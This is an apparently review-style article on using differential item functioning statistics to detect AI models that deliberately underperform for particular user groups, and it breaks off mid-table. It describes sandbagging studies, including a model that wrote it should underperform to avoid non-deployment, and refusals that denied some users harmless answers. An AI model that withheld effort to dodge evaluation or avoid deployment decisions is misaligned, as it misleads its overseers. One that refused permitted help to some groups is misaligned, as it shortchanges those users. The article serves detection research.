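# Differential item functioning as a test for AI models that deliberately underperform for particular user groups

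## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. Educational testers look for DIF in school and licensing exams, where it can point to an unfair question. The same statistics might help investigate AI models that underperform for particular groups of users. For example, a model might answer chemistry questions well for most users, but worse for users who say they come from one particular country. Its wrong answers would look like ordinary mistakes, and no user could see the pattern from their own conversation alone. Someone who suspected it would have to compare answers across users, then work out whether the difference came from the model, the questions or the users. If it came from the model, they would also have to work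 out whether anyone intended it.

No published study appears to have used DIF across user groups to catch a model that underperforms on purpose. The evidence comes from related studies that treat language models as test-takers, or that examine models that deliberately underperform or answer differently for different people.

### Two meanings of sandbagging

Researchers use the word "sandbagging" for two things. Perez and colleagues used it in 2022 for giving worse answers to users who seem less educated. Their test described the user as "very educated" or "very uneducated" and then posed questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) classes this behavior as a kind of sycophancy, which means fitting answers to the user's apparent beliefs. Sandbagging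 in this sense does not require a plan. Human raters who know little about a topic probably reward answers that agree with them, and training on those ratings could teach a model to give less accurate answers to less educated people.

Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) gave "sandbagging" its other meaning, strategic underperformance on the evaluations that developers and governments use to judge what a model can do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes their experiment, in which they instructed a model to answer wrongly wherever a right answer might reveal dangerous information. The model failed questions that it answered readily under control instructions. In a related study by another team, a model learned from its instructions that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It scored lower than it did without that warning,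 and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

AI companies now routinely check for this second kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes one such check. A model graded transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of holding back, and a researcher read the nine most suspicious transcripts in the random sample. In two of them, a version of Mythos 5 without the usual harmlessness safeguards reasoned that it should not try too hard to help a dangerous DNA order get past screening. Anthropic found no concerning instances in the final model.

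Targeted sandbagging combines the two meanings, because the model underperforms for a group of users, as in the first, and does so deliberately, as in the second. Showing it therefore requires evidence of both. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found real gaps between user groups but did not show that anyone intended them. In the experiment by van der Weij and colleagues, the underperformance was clearly deliberate, because the experimenters wrote its purpose into the instructions, but no user group was involved. *Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* reports a smaller finding that lies somewhere between these two. Models gave less detailed advice about antidepressants to a user stressed about robbing a bank than to one stressed about an exam, although nothing in the prompt suggested a strategic reason to hold back.

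Two episodes outside the laboratory resemble the chemistry case. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened help to people working on frontier AI development. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, under which the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company made the restriction visible and apologised (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The weakening was hidden and deliberate, but the topic of the request triggered it, regardless of who the user was. The company, not the model, made the decision, and machinery around the model carried it out. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a company could aim the same machinery at a demographic group, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

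The other episode involves particular groups, but there is no proof that the underperformance was deliberate. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the security company CrowdStrike gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 coding tasks with irrelevant details added. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. A commentary in Lawfare cites a rate of 27% insecure code for an industrial control system "based in Tibet", but says CrowdStrike may have picked out its most egregious results. Even if the effect is as large as it looks, the code alone cannot show whether somebody built it in or whether it was a side effect of training on political material.

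### Ability, impact and DIF

An item is one question or task, here scored right or wrong. Ability is what the whole test is meant to measure, and the simplest estimate of it is the total score. The focal group is the one we suspect is treated worse, and the reference group is the one we compare it with. In the chemistry case, the focal group is the users who name the one country, and the reference group is everyone else.

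The idea is easiest to see with human test-takers. Suppose 200 students from each group answer a chemistry item, and 70% of the reference group get it right against 50% of the focal group. Perhaps the focal group knows less chemistry. Testers call such a real difference in ability *impact*. Or perhaps the groups know equally much and this one item is harder for the focal group for some other reason, which is DIF. Both can be true at once, as Halpin, in *Part 2*, a set of workshop notes on the subject, points out. To separate them, a tester sorts the students by their scores on the rest of the test and compares like with like. In these invented figures the gap disappears:

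| Score on the rest of the test | Reference group | Focal group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 50 right (40%) | 60 of 150 right (40%) | none |
| High | 120 of 150 right (80%) | 40 of 50 right (80%) | none |
| All students | 140 of 200 right (70%) | 100 of 200 right (50%) | 20 points |

The focal group simply has more low scorers. The next table has the same bottom row, but here the two groups have equal numbers of low and high scorers, and the gap remains in both bands:

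| Score on the rest of the test | Reference group | Focal group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 of 100 right (50%) | 30 of 100 right (30%) | 20 points |
| High | 90 of 100 right (90%) | 70 of 100 right (70%) | 20 points |
| All students | 140 of 200 right (70%) | 100 of 200 right (50%) | 20 points |

Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* analyses a real 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. It uses the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which divides test-takers into score bands, compares the two groups' odds of success within each band, and pools the results into one ratio. A ratio of 1 means no DIF. On item 8, 55% of the males and 47% of the females answered correctly, but after matching the ratio was 1.24 in the males' favour, which could be due to chance. On item 20, 28% of the males and 16% of the females answered correctly, and the matched ratio was 1.86,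 which is far too large to be due to chance.

Item 12 did show moderate DIF, although the females led by only three points, less than half the raw gap on item 8. The males had done slightly better on the test as a whole, so an item on which they fell behind stood out once Briggs compared students with similar totals. The size of a raw gap therefore does not reliably show whether an item has DIF.

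A DIF flag does not by itself show that an item is unfair. An item can draw on a secondary skill that belongs in the test, and a group with less practice in that skill will do worse on the item for a legitimate reason. This seems to be common. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test items. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. Briggs therefore splits the work into two stages. The first is a statistical test for DIF, and in the second, subject experts try to explain any DIF found.

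### The two-parameter model

Score bands are crude. Item response theory (IRT) replaces them with a formula for the chance that a given test-taker gets a given item right. The usual version has two parameters for each item:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of a right answer, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so θ − b is how far the test-taker is above or below the item. When the two are equal, the exponential term equals 1 and P is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises around that point. With a = 1, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a test-taker one unit below it succeeds 27% of the time. With a = 2, the figures are 88% and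 12%. The exponential function, exp, gives P an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1.

The formula is simpler when written for the log-odds of success, which equal a(θ − b). Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, and their unit is the logit.

Impact is a difference between the groups in θ, while DIF is a difference between the groups in an item's a or b. In one of Briggs's illustrations, an item has the same discrimination for both groups, 1.2, but a difficulty of 0 for the reference group and 0.8 for the focal group. At θ = 0, a reference test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and an equally able focal test-taker has about a 28% chance. This is uniform DIF, because the focal group is at a disadvantage at every level of ability and the disadvantage is always the same size on the log-odds scale.

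In another of his illustrations, the item's difficulty is 0 for both groups, but its discrimination is 1.5 for the reference group and 0.6 for the focal group. Among test-takers one unit above average ability, 82% of the reference group answer correctly, compared with 65% of the focal group. One unit below average, the figures are 18% and 35%. This is non-uniform DIF, and a method that averages over all levels of ability can miss it because the opposite gaps cancel out.

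The scale has no natural zero. Adding the same number to every θ and every b changes no prediction, so difficulties estimated separately for two groups are not directly comparable. Testers therefore assume that certain items, called anchor items, work the same way for both groups, and use them to align the two scales. Halpin describes this procedure as circular because it assumes for some items what the analysis is supposed to test.

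### Who takes the test

An exam involves students, who vary in ability, and questions, which vary in difficulty. Testing a suspected model involves the question, the model and the user, so an investigator has to decide which of the three to treat as the test-taker. There are three workable ways to set up the analysis, and the investigator can use each to study something different.

In layout A, the test-takers are models. Many models answer each item twice, once for a user from the reference group and once for a user from the focal group. Treating models as test-takers is now common practice. For example, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, with prompts as items and safe responses as correct answers.

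The closest published work to layout A compares languages, whereas layout A would compare users. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models the same mathematics and general-knowledge items in several languages. Their anchors were the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages, and they tested how far each remaining item's difficulty shifted from its English value. After they adjusted for some languages being harder overall, the shifts came from particular items rather than from a language as a whole.

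Layout A can identify problem items, but not which model is responsible. Each item's difficulty is estimated from all the models together, so if one model in a hundred deliberately fails a chemistry item for the focal group, the success rate on that item drops by only one percentage point, which is too little to notice. A flagged item has caused problems for many models, which suggests a bad translation or a shared quirk of training data more than sabotage by one company.

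Comparing groups of models narrows the search a little. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic on a benchmark of harmful requests, matching them on their overall tendency to refuse. They state that one developer's models being safer on average is not DIF, and that flagging an item for DIF does not establish why the difference occurs. An investigator who wants to single out one odd model needs a different tool, such as a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers is, given their estimated ability.

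In layout B, the model suspected of underperforming answers the same items under many written user descriptions, and each description counts as a test-taker. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used similar material. They put a short biography before each multiple-choice question, varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin, and found lower accuracy for some groups. They compared accuracy directly and did not use DIF. The model giving the answers is known in layout B, and the analysis can show whether the description changes those answers, and on which items.

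However, the test-takers hardly differ in ability, because the same model answers under every description. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), models answered reading questions in the role of stronger and weaker students. The personas typically disagreed on 23% of the answers, but the strong ones beat the weak ones by only 0.034 logits, which is less than one percentage point on an even-chance item. This figure applies only loosely here, because playing a student is different from talking to one. Still, it suggests that sorting descriptions into ability bands would often mean sorting noise. Using the same model throughout also means that a real difference in knowledge cannot explain an overall gap, such as the model doing worse under every description that names a certain country.

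In layout C, the test-takers are real people using one model, and each person's successes and failures form the test record. The ability being measured is that of the user and the model together, since a clear question gets a better answer. This layout can show that people from the focal country fail at chemistry tasks more often than other people who succeed equally often on their other tasks. It is the only one of the three layouts that measures what actual users get. Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that their own set-up is unlike ordinary use and call for studies of natural conversations. But people choose their own questions and wording, so two users seldom face the same item, and a gap in the records could come from the requests as easily as from the model.

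### Three views and where they part

One view is that matched, item-by-item comparison is best, because a raw gap between user groups reflects both how the model treats people and how the people and their questions differ. A second view is that an identity swap is simpler and better. It puts the same question to the same model twice and changes only the description of the user, so it requires no matching. A third view is that no comparison of answers can show whether underperformance is deliberate, because an accident of training can produce the same answers as a plan.

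These views differ on four points. The first is what to match on, since a score that the model helped to produce may already reflect the harm. The second is whether the signal shows in single items or in overall scores. Detecting a model that does slightly worse on everything is very different from detecting one that fails a few chosen questions. The third is how often each method would flag honest models. The fourth is what a flag proves once chance has been ruled out.

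## The case for comparing matched users item by item

An investigator with a company's records of real use can see which tasks each user brought to the model and, with some marking, whether the answers were right. This is layout C, with real people as the test-takers. Suppose users from the focal country got a right answer on 45% of a certain kind of chemistry task, and everyone else on 60%. This gap means little by itself, and the argument for DIF starts there. Users differ in how well they ask, and nobody in the records has an exact counterpart in the other group. One person gives the concentrations, the units and the form of answer wanted, while another types half a sentence. If the focal group has more beginners, or more people writing in a second language, it will do worse even with a model that treats everyone alike.

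Matching deals with this by comparing people who do equally well on their other tasks. Someone who asks clearly about physics and cooking probably asks clearly about chemistry too, so success on other tasks roughly measures how well that person and the model work together. A large raw gap doesn't necessarily indicate DIF. On Stewart and colleagues' benchmark of harmful requests, models available only through a developer's own service averaged 0.776, and models with downloadable weights averaged 0.507. Once they matched models on overall tendency to refuse, they flagged none of the 398 items for DIF.

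Overall scores can also hide a problem. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for people who write biology tests, analyzes two data sets. In the first, from a real test, two groups' total scores differed although no item was biased. In the second, a simulation, the groups had identical distributions of total scores although some items were biased against one of them. A company that tracked only average success by country would miss a case like the simulated one.

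Item-level results can also help the investigator find the cause of a gap. If the flagged tasks all concern toxic compounds, a safety filter may be treating nationality as a sign of danger. If they are all long word problems, language is a likelier cause. *Checking Equity* describes a Czech medical school admission test on which women did better than equally able men on one question, about childhood illnesses. Experts attributed this to women there spending more time with children, an explanation they would not have reached from a gap in total scores. The faculty kept the question because doctors need to know the answer.

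Another reason to prefer records of real use is that real users reveal who they are through spelling, location, payment details and months of earlier conversation. An investigator who writes a one-line description of a user has to guess which of these the model responds to. A model is also less likely to treat ordinary traffic as a test, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list sandbagging on evaluations that a model recognises among the reasons to distrust benchmark scores.

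People choose their own questions, so the investigator must first sort requests into narrow types, such as balancing an equation or finding the yield of a reaction, and treat each type as one item. If a type is too broad, the two groups may be asking for different things within it.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Mantel and Haenszel published their method in 1959 for retrospective studies of disease, in which researchers work from records because they cannot choose who is exposed to a risk. An investigator with chatbot records is in a similar position. Holland and Thayer applied the method to test questions in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (1986).

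Take one type of chemistry task and 300 users from each group. The investigator sorts the users by their success on all their other tasks. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that this puts 100 users from each group in each of three bands. These figures are invented:

| Success on other tasks | Reference group, right / wrong | Focal group, right / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 / 60 | 25 / 75 | 2.00 |
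| Middle | 60 / 40 | 43 / 57 | 1.99 |
| High | 80 / 20 | 67 / 33 | 1.97 |

In the low band the odds of success are 40/60 for the reference group and 25/75 for the focal group, so the reference group's odds are twice as high. The procedure pools the bands into one common odds ratio:

common odds ratio = sum of (A × D / N) ÷ sum of (B × C / N)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers from the reference group, C and D are the same counts for the focal group, and N is the number of users, here 200. The numerator is the sum of A × D/N over the three bands, which is 40 × 75/200 + 60 × 57/200 + 80 × 33/200 = 15 + 17.1 + 13.2 = 45.3. The denominator is the sum of B × C/N, which is 7.5 + 8.6 + 6.7 = 22.8. The common odds ratio is 45.3/22.8, or about 1.99.

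The Mantel-Haenszel test shows whether the ratio is statistically significant. If group made no difference, the expected count for each group would be half of the 315 right answers, or 157.5. The reference group has 180. The test statistic is 14.5, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about once in 7,000 times.

Matching doesn't change the overall gap of 15 points here because the bands are the same size for both groups. Real bands would be uneven. Suppose the reference group had 150 users in the low band, 100 in the middle and 50 in the high band, and the focal group had the reverse, with each group's success rate in each band unchanged. The overall success rates would then be 53% for the reference group and 52% for the focal group, because the focal group's larger share of skilled askers would make up for what the model withheld. An investigator who looked only at those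 two figures would see no problem, but the common odds ratio would still be 1.99.

An odds ratio is hard to picture, so ETS (Educational Testing Service, the American organisation where much of this work began) also uses a plainer figure. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) explains that ETS detects DIF with Mantel-Haenszel and describes it with a procedure called standardization. Standardization averages the gaps in success rate across the bands, and one common version weights each band by its number of focal test-takers. In the table, the gaps are 15, 17 and 13 points, so focal users get on average 15 fewer right answers per hundred tasks than matched reference users.

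### The ETS classes

ETS converts the common odds ratio to its own scale of item difficulty by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. Zero means no DIF, and a negative value means the item is harder for the focal group. The chemistry task scores −2.35 × 0.687, or about −1.61.

Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, gives the rules for sorting items into three classes, all of which ignore the minus sign:

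- Class A: the value is below 1.0, or is not significantly different from zero.
- Class C: the value is at least 1.5 and is also significantly greater than 1.0.
- Class B: everything else.

Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) translate the boundaries into success rates in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*. When a reference test-taker has a 50% chance of success, an equally able focal test-taker has about a 39% chance if the value is −1 and about a 35% chance if it is −1.5.

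The chemistry task's value of 1.61 is large enough for class C, but class C also requires a one-sided significance test at the usual 5% level. With a standard error of about 0.42, the value must exceed 1.0 by 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.68. It exceeds 1.0 by only 0.61, so the task falls in class B. With the same success rates and 375 users per group instead of 300, the task would just reach class C. Versions of the rules differ, and Briggs classifies items by size alone, without the significance tests, which puts the task in class C even with 300 users per group.

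ETS lets test assemblers use a class C question only if the test needs it. They must document the reason, and an independent reviewer must agree. If the DIF is found after an exam, people who did not work on the test review the question before ETS reports any scores and remove it from scoring if it may be unfair.

However, Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for class C often has low detection rates even when samples are large. This is unsurprising, because an item whose true value is exactly 1.5 will come out below 1.5 in about half of all samples, however many people take the test. For an investigation of an AI model, the estimate and its margin of error are therefore more useful than the class letter. Here the estimate is 1.61, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 2.4. This is strong evidence of some disadvantage,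 but it doesn't show whether the disadvantage is modest or severe.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression uses the matching score itself in place of bands. The investigator fits three models to each item, each with one more term than the last:

1. log-odds of success = β0 + β1 × score
2. log-odds of success = β0 + β1 × score + β2 × group
3. log-odds of success = β0 + β1 × score + β2 × group + β3 × score × group

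Group is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. If model 2 fits significantly better than model 1, the item has uniform DIF. If model 3 fits significantly better than model 2, the DIF changes with the score, so it is non-uniform. Briggs ran both tests on item 20 of his mathematics exam, which had the largest gap between matched boys and girls. Adding the group term improved the fit significantly (p = 0.00002), but adding the last term did not (p = 0.96). The girls' disadvantage on that item was about the same, in logits, for weak and strong students.

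For the chemistry task, with the three bands as the score, β2 is about −0.69 and β3 is close to zero. This agrees with the Mantel-Haenszel result, since 0.69 is the logarithm of 1.99. The two methods give different results when the harm falls on only some of the focal group. Suppose the model holds back only from people skilled enough to use what it tells them. Focal users in the low and middle bands then do as well as reference users, with 40 and 60 right answers, but in the high band they get 55 right instead of 80. Mantel-Haenszel averages this with the two unaffected bands, so the common odds ratio falls to 1.42 and the ETS value is −0.83, which puts the item in class A. Model 3 detects that the gap changes across bands, with a p-value of about 0.006.

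With as many users as a popular chatbot has, even negligible differences between groups can be statistically significant. Cichrová and colleagues analysed a health survey of 180,553 adolescents and found significant uniform DIF between 11- and 15-year-olds on six of the eight symptoms. On some of these, such as nervousness, the difference was negligible by every measure they tried. Analysts therefore also require a minimum effect size. In logistic regression, they usually measure effect size by how much R² rises when they add the group terms to the model. R² is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model accounts for the answers.

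There is less agreement on where to set that minimum. Under a widely used pair of thresholds from 2001, a rise below 0.035 is negligible and one of 0.07 or more is large. Cichrová and colleagues tried these thresholds on simulated tests with known DIF, running each of 1,008 set-ups 1,000 times. Only 27% of items with uniform DIF and 9% of those with non-uniform DIF were classified correctly. The researchers propose thresholds of 0.01 and 0.021 for uniform DIF, which raised the share classified correctly to 63%, and 0.002 and 0.008 for non-uniform DIF, which raised it to 42%.

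The choice of threshold changes how the chemistry task in the table is classified. Adding group raises R² by about 0.03, which is negligible by the 2001 thresholds and large by the proposed ones, while ETS would put the task in class B. Investigators have to fix the threshold before seeing the data, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives the result they want.

The simulations also suggest that harm to only some of the focal group will often go unnoticed. Logistic regression missed 24% of the items with uniform DIF and 47% of those with non-uniform DIF.

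Mantel-Haenszel still has one advantage over logistic regression, because it doesn't assume any particular pattern in how success rises with the score. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of success follow a straight line, and a poor fit to that line can distort the comparison.

### Item response theory and anchor items

Both methods usually match people on their total number of right answers. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in their review, *Differential Item Functioning*, that this is safe if every item has the same discrimination, because the total then contains all the information about ability in the answers. If discriminations differ, the total loses some of that information, and groups of different average ability can still differ on an item after matching, even when no item has DIF.

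Totals have a more basic problem in chatbot records, because no two users attempt the same set of tasks. Ten successes out of twelve easy requests and ten out of forty hard ones give the same total. IRT estimates ability from whichever items a person attempted, allowing for how difficult and discriminating each one is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this property to place AI models on a common scale from different subsets of a benchmark. This property is probably the strongest reason to use IRT for layout C.

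Halpin describes the usual test. The analyst fixes the reference group's abilities at an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and estimates the average and spread of the focal group's abilities from the data. The analyst then fits a statistical model to the answers twice. The first fit gives every item the same difficulty and discrimination in both groups. The second allows both values to differ between groups for the item under study. If the second fit is significantly better, the item has DIF. Because either value may differ, the test covers both uniform and non-uniform DIF.

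The other items serve as anchors, but some of them may have DIF too. A common remedy, purification, is to test every item, drop the flagged ones from the anchors, and test the rest again. Halpin applies it to eight questions about depression, comparing answers by gender. The first round flagged two, "Go to their room and cry" and "Feel restless and walk around", and both remained significant in the second round, though less strongly. Zwick found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction but can weaken it when the DIF is balanced. Targeted sandbagging would produce DIF in one direction, so purification suits it.

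Good anchors would be tasks on which nobody could have a motive to make the model give the focal group worse answers, such as fixing grammar or converting recipes. If the model underperforms on those tasks too, the comparison fails, a problem shared by any matching score built from the model's own answers. Wallin and Huang show that, at least when all items have the same discrimination, an investigator can avoid anchors by measuring how much harder one item is than another within each group and comparing the two differences. This could show that toxic-compound tasks are harder relative to grammar tasks for focal users than for everyone else, but not which of the two kinds of task had changed.

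IRT needs more data than the other methods. *Checking Equity* advises more than 500 people in each group for the version it covers, while Mantel-Haenszel works with small samples. Discrimination is especially hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models in half and fitted each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in the first half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the second. Adding assumptions about plausible values raised the figure to 76%. With a few dozen test-takers per group, an apparent difference in discrimination could easily be noise.

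Mantel-Haenszel is a sensible first test, partly because a company accused on the basis of its results can check the calculations by hand. The interaction test in logistic regression should accompany it, since a model that underperforms only for capable users could otherwise go undetected. IRT becomes necessary when users' tasks overlap too little for a common score. Briggs describes a combined method, implemented in the program lordif, that runs the three logistic models on an IRT estimate of ability and repeats the analysis until the flagged items stop changing.

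### People with a motive to distort their answers

Psychologists have already used DIF to look for deliberately distorted answers from job applicants. Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2001), in *Effects of the Testing Situation on Item Responding*, compared applicants with non-applicants on the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire, where applicants have an obvious reason to look good. They also compared groups defined by their scores on a measure of impression management, the tendency to describe oneself in a flattering way. Using several IRT methods, they found that items and scales worked differently across testing situations, which they interpreted as evidence of faking. They concluded that comparing groups defined by impression-management scores is a problematic way to study faking. The comparison of applicants with non-applicants is the better model for work on AI, because those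 groups differ in a circumstance that creates a motive to fake.

A later study, *Do Applicants and Incumbents Respond to Personality Item Similarly?* (2011), compared 1,509 applicants with 1,568 incumbents, who already had the job, on 90 items from a version of the same questionnaire. The analysis assumed that people agree most with statements close to their own level of a trait. A very sociable person may therefore reject "I quite like parties" as too weak, so agreement rises with sociability and then falls. The study predicted that distortion would make this fall smaller among applicants, presumably because agreeing looks better. DIF appeared on 50 of the 90 items, but only 11 of those differed in the predicted direction.

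Only 11 of the study's 50 flagged items matched the prediction about faking, so only those 11 count as evidence of it. The other 39 differed for some reason that the theory of faking did not anticipate. Applicants and incumbents were not assigned to their groups at random, and incumbents have been hired and have spent time in the job. The study also had no record of each person's honest answers to check against. The same would be true of chatbot records, so an investigator should write down in advance which tasks a sandbagging model would fail, and for whom.

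DeMars and Wise (2010), in *Can Differential Rapid-Guessing Behavior Lead to Differential Item Functioning?*, studied low effort, which is closer to sandbagging than flattery is. Some test-takers in both groups answered too fast to have read the question, and the focal group did so more often. Easy items with a larger difference in rapid guessing were more likely to show DIF, because guessing lowers scores most on questions people would otherwise have got right. They concluded that a group's behavior can cause DIF even when nothing is wrong with the items' content. This supports the idea that withheld effort shows up in item-level results. However, an honest model could produce the same pattern if focal users happen to write their chemistry questions in more of a hurry.

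These studies differ from the AI case because the job applicants and the guessers were the test-takers, so the group label and the suspect behaviour belonged to the same people. In layout C, the users have the group label but the model's behaviour is suspect, and the studies of human faking provide no method for separating the users' effects from the model's.

### Software, and tests on AI models so far

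Free software for all three methods has existed for years. In the statistical language R, the packages difR and difNLR cover the classical and regression methods, mirt covers IRT, and ShinyItemAnalysis offers many of the same analyses without programming. These packages were designed for people taking tests, but they accept any table of right and wrong answers.

At least one package is meant for AI evaluation data. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.validity* (2026) includes a DIF function that runs Mantel-Haenszel with five score bands and flags every item whose value on the ETS scale is beyond 1.0 in either direction. It doesn't test for significance, so with 50 users per group, spread across bands as in the chemistry example, it would flag roughly a third of fair items by chance. Its sign is also the opposite of ETS's, so the chemistry task would come out at +1.61,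 and a reader used to ETS reports would conclude that the model favoured the focal group. The most serious problem for layout C is that the function matches people on their number of right answers without adjusting for how many tasks each person attempted, so someone who asked three questions and got three good answers would count as a weak user.

Stewart and colleagues guarded more carefully against chance findings in their comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models. They simulated 5,000 sets of answers in which no item had DIF, recorded the largest statistic in each set, and flagged a real item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maximums. If the simulation is realistic, this limits the chance of any false flag across the benchmark to about 5%. Mantel-Haenszel flagged 13 items and logistic regression 17, but most of the flags disappeared when they matched models on narrower scores.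 In their comparison of languages, Dhar and colleagues instead limited the expected share of false flags among all flags to 5%. An investigator could use either safeguard on user records.

Unlike those two teams, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues were looking for sandbagging, and they knew which models were doing it because they had given the instructions. They used system prompts to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some versions limited this to a single category of harmful request or to prompts containing a trigger phrase. A person-fit statistic detected at least 80% of these selective cases, at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. Their paper uses "targeted" to refer to the category of request, and the study did not involve user groups.

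To test DIF directly, experimenters would instruct a model to fail one group of users on certain tasks. They would collect realistic conversations with it from both groups and give the records, mixed with those of an honest model, to an analyst who did not know which was which. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

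## The case for swapping the user's identity

An investigator working from records of real use can never be sure that a gap between groups comes from the model rather than from the users' own questions and wording. An identity swap removes that doubt because the investigator sends the same chemistry question, word for word, under both descriptions of the user, in separate conversations. The question's difficulty and the model's knowledge of chemistry are the same each time, so the investigator doesn't need score bands or anchor items to match for ability. If the answers differ by more than they normally vary from one attempt to the next, the change of description caused the difference.

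Swapping the user's identity also requires much less access. DIF on real users requires records that a company under suspicion may not hand over. Anyone with an account can run an identity swap on as many questions as they can afford, including ones that real users seldom ask.

Keeping the model and the question fixed matters because both can affect answers more than the description of the user does. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often language models refuse harmless requests under different demographic personas. The model made the most difference, followed by the task and then the persona. Letting the model or the task vary could easily hide an effect of the persona or produce a difference that looks like one.

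The swap works only if the right answer is the same for both users. A safe dose of a drug may differ between a child and an adult, and a good explanation for a beginner differs from a good one for a chemist. Multiple-choice science questions therefore suit the method better than requests for advice.

### McNemar's test

Suppose an investigator puts 1,000 chemistry questions to a model under both descriptions and gets these invented results:

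| | Right for the focal user | Wrong for the focal user |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the reference user | 720 | 60 |
| Wrong for the reference user | 30 | 190 |

The model answers 780 questions correctly for the reference user and 750 for the focal user, a gap of three percentage points. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, ignores the 910 questions on which the model was right both times or wrong both times. It uses only the 90 on which the two results differed. If the description had no effect, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the split would be close to 45 and 45. The test statistic is

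(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10

and chance alone would produce one at least that large about once in 640 times. An analyst who ignored the pairing, and compared 780 out of 1,000 with 750 out of 1,000 as if the questions were unrelated, would get a p-value of about 0.11. That is too weak to support any conclusion.

McNemar's test is a special case of the Mantel-Haenszel procedure in which each question is its own band, with one answer from each group. The common odds ratio then reduces to 60/30, or 2. The two methods therefore share their arithmetic but make the groups comparable in different ways. DIF sorts people into bands after they have answered, while the swap fixes everything except the user's description before the model answers.

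Language models usually vary in their answers to the same prompt, so some of the 90 differences would appear even if the investigator sent the same description twice. This variation goes equally in both directions, so it doesn't create a gap on average, but it makes a small real gap harder to detect. Repeating each question several times under each description reduces the problem. With perhaps 50 repeats, the investigator can also compare success rates on a single question, which gives the item-by-item detail that is one of DIF's attractions. The investigator still needs many different questions, because 50 answers about one reaction reveal little about the rest of chemistry.

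### Experiments up to 2025

Perez and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, the 2022 test that found less accurate answers for less educated users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that the team did not report accuracy without a user description. The result therefore can't show whether uneducated users got worse answers than usual or educated users got better ones. Outsiders couldn't check this on the same models because the models were not public.

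Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tried to reproduce the effect on six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024). They used 750 reasoning tasks, which they picked by hand because many benchmark questions contain mistakes. Accuracy fell by about 1% on average with either kind of biography, which was not significant, and it was 0.1% higher for uneducated users than for educated users. The replication was loose because its tasks tested common sense, arithmetic and scientific reasoning, while Perez and colleagues had used the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. A model that tends to tell people what they already believe has more opportunity to make mistakes on questions about misconceptions than on arithmetic problems.

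Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B in the same year and found large effects in some conditions. They used 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, against 3.61% with no user description. Neither trait alone raised the rate much, since Claude refused 3.77% of questions from educated foreign users and 3.01% from less educated Americans. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama 3 refused fewer than 2% of questions in every condition.

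The paired design shows that Claude could answer some of the questions it refused. One SciQ question was about which bombs release far more of their energy as heat than conventional bombs do. With no user biography, Claude correctly answered "nuclear bombs." When the biography described a less educated Russian user, Claude declined to discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music.

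The biographies in the main experiment differed in many ways at once, so the researchers also wrote pairs with the same hobbies and similar language in which only the level of education changed. These are the percentages of SciQ questions that each model got right, with refusals counted as failures:

| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
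|---|---|---|---|---|---|
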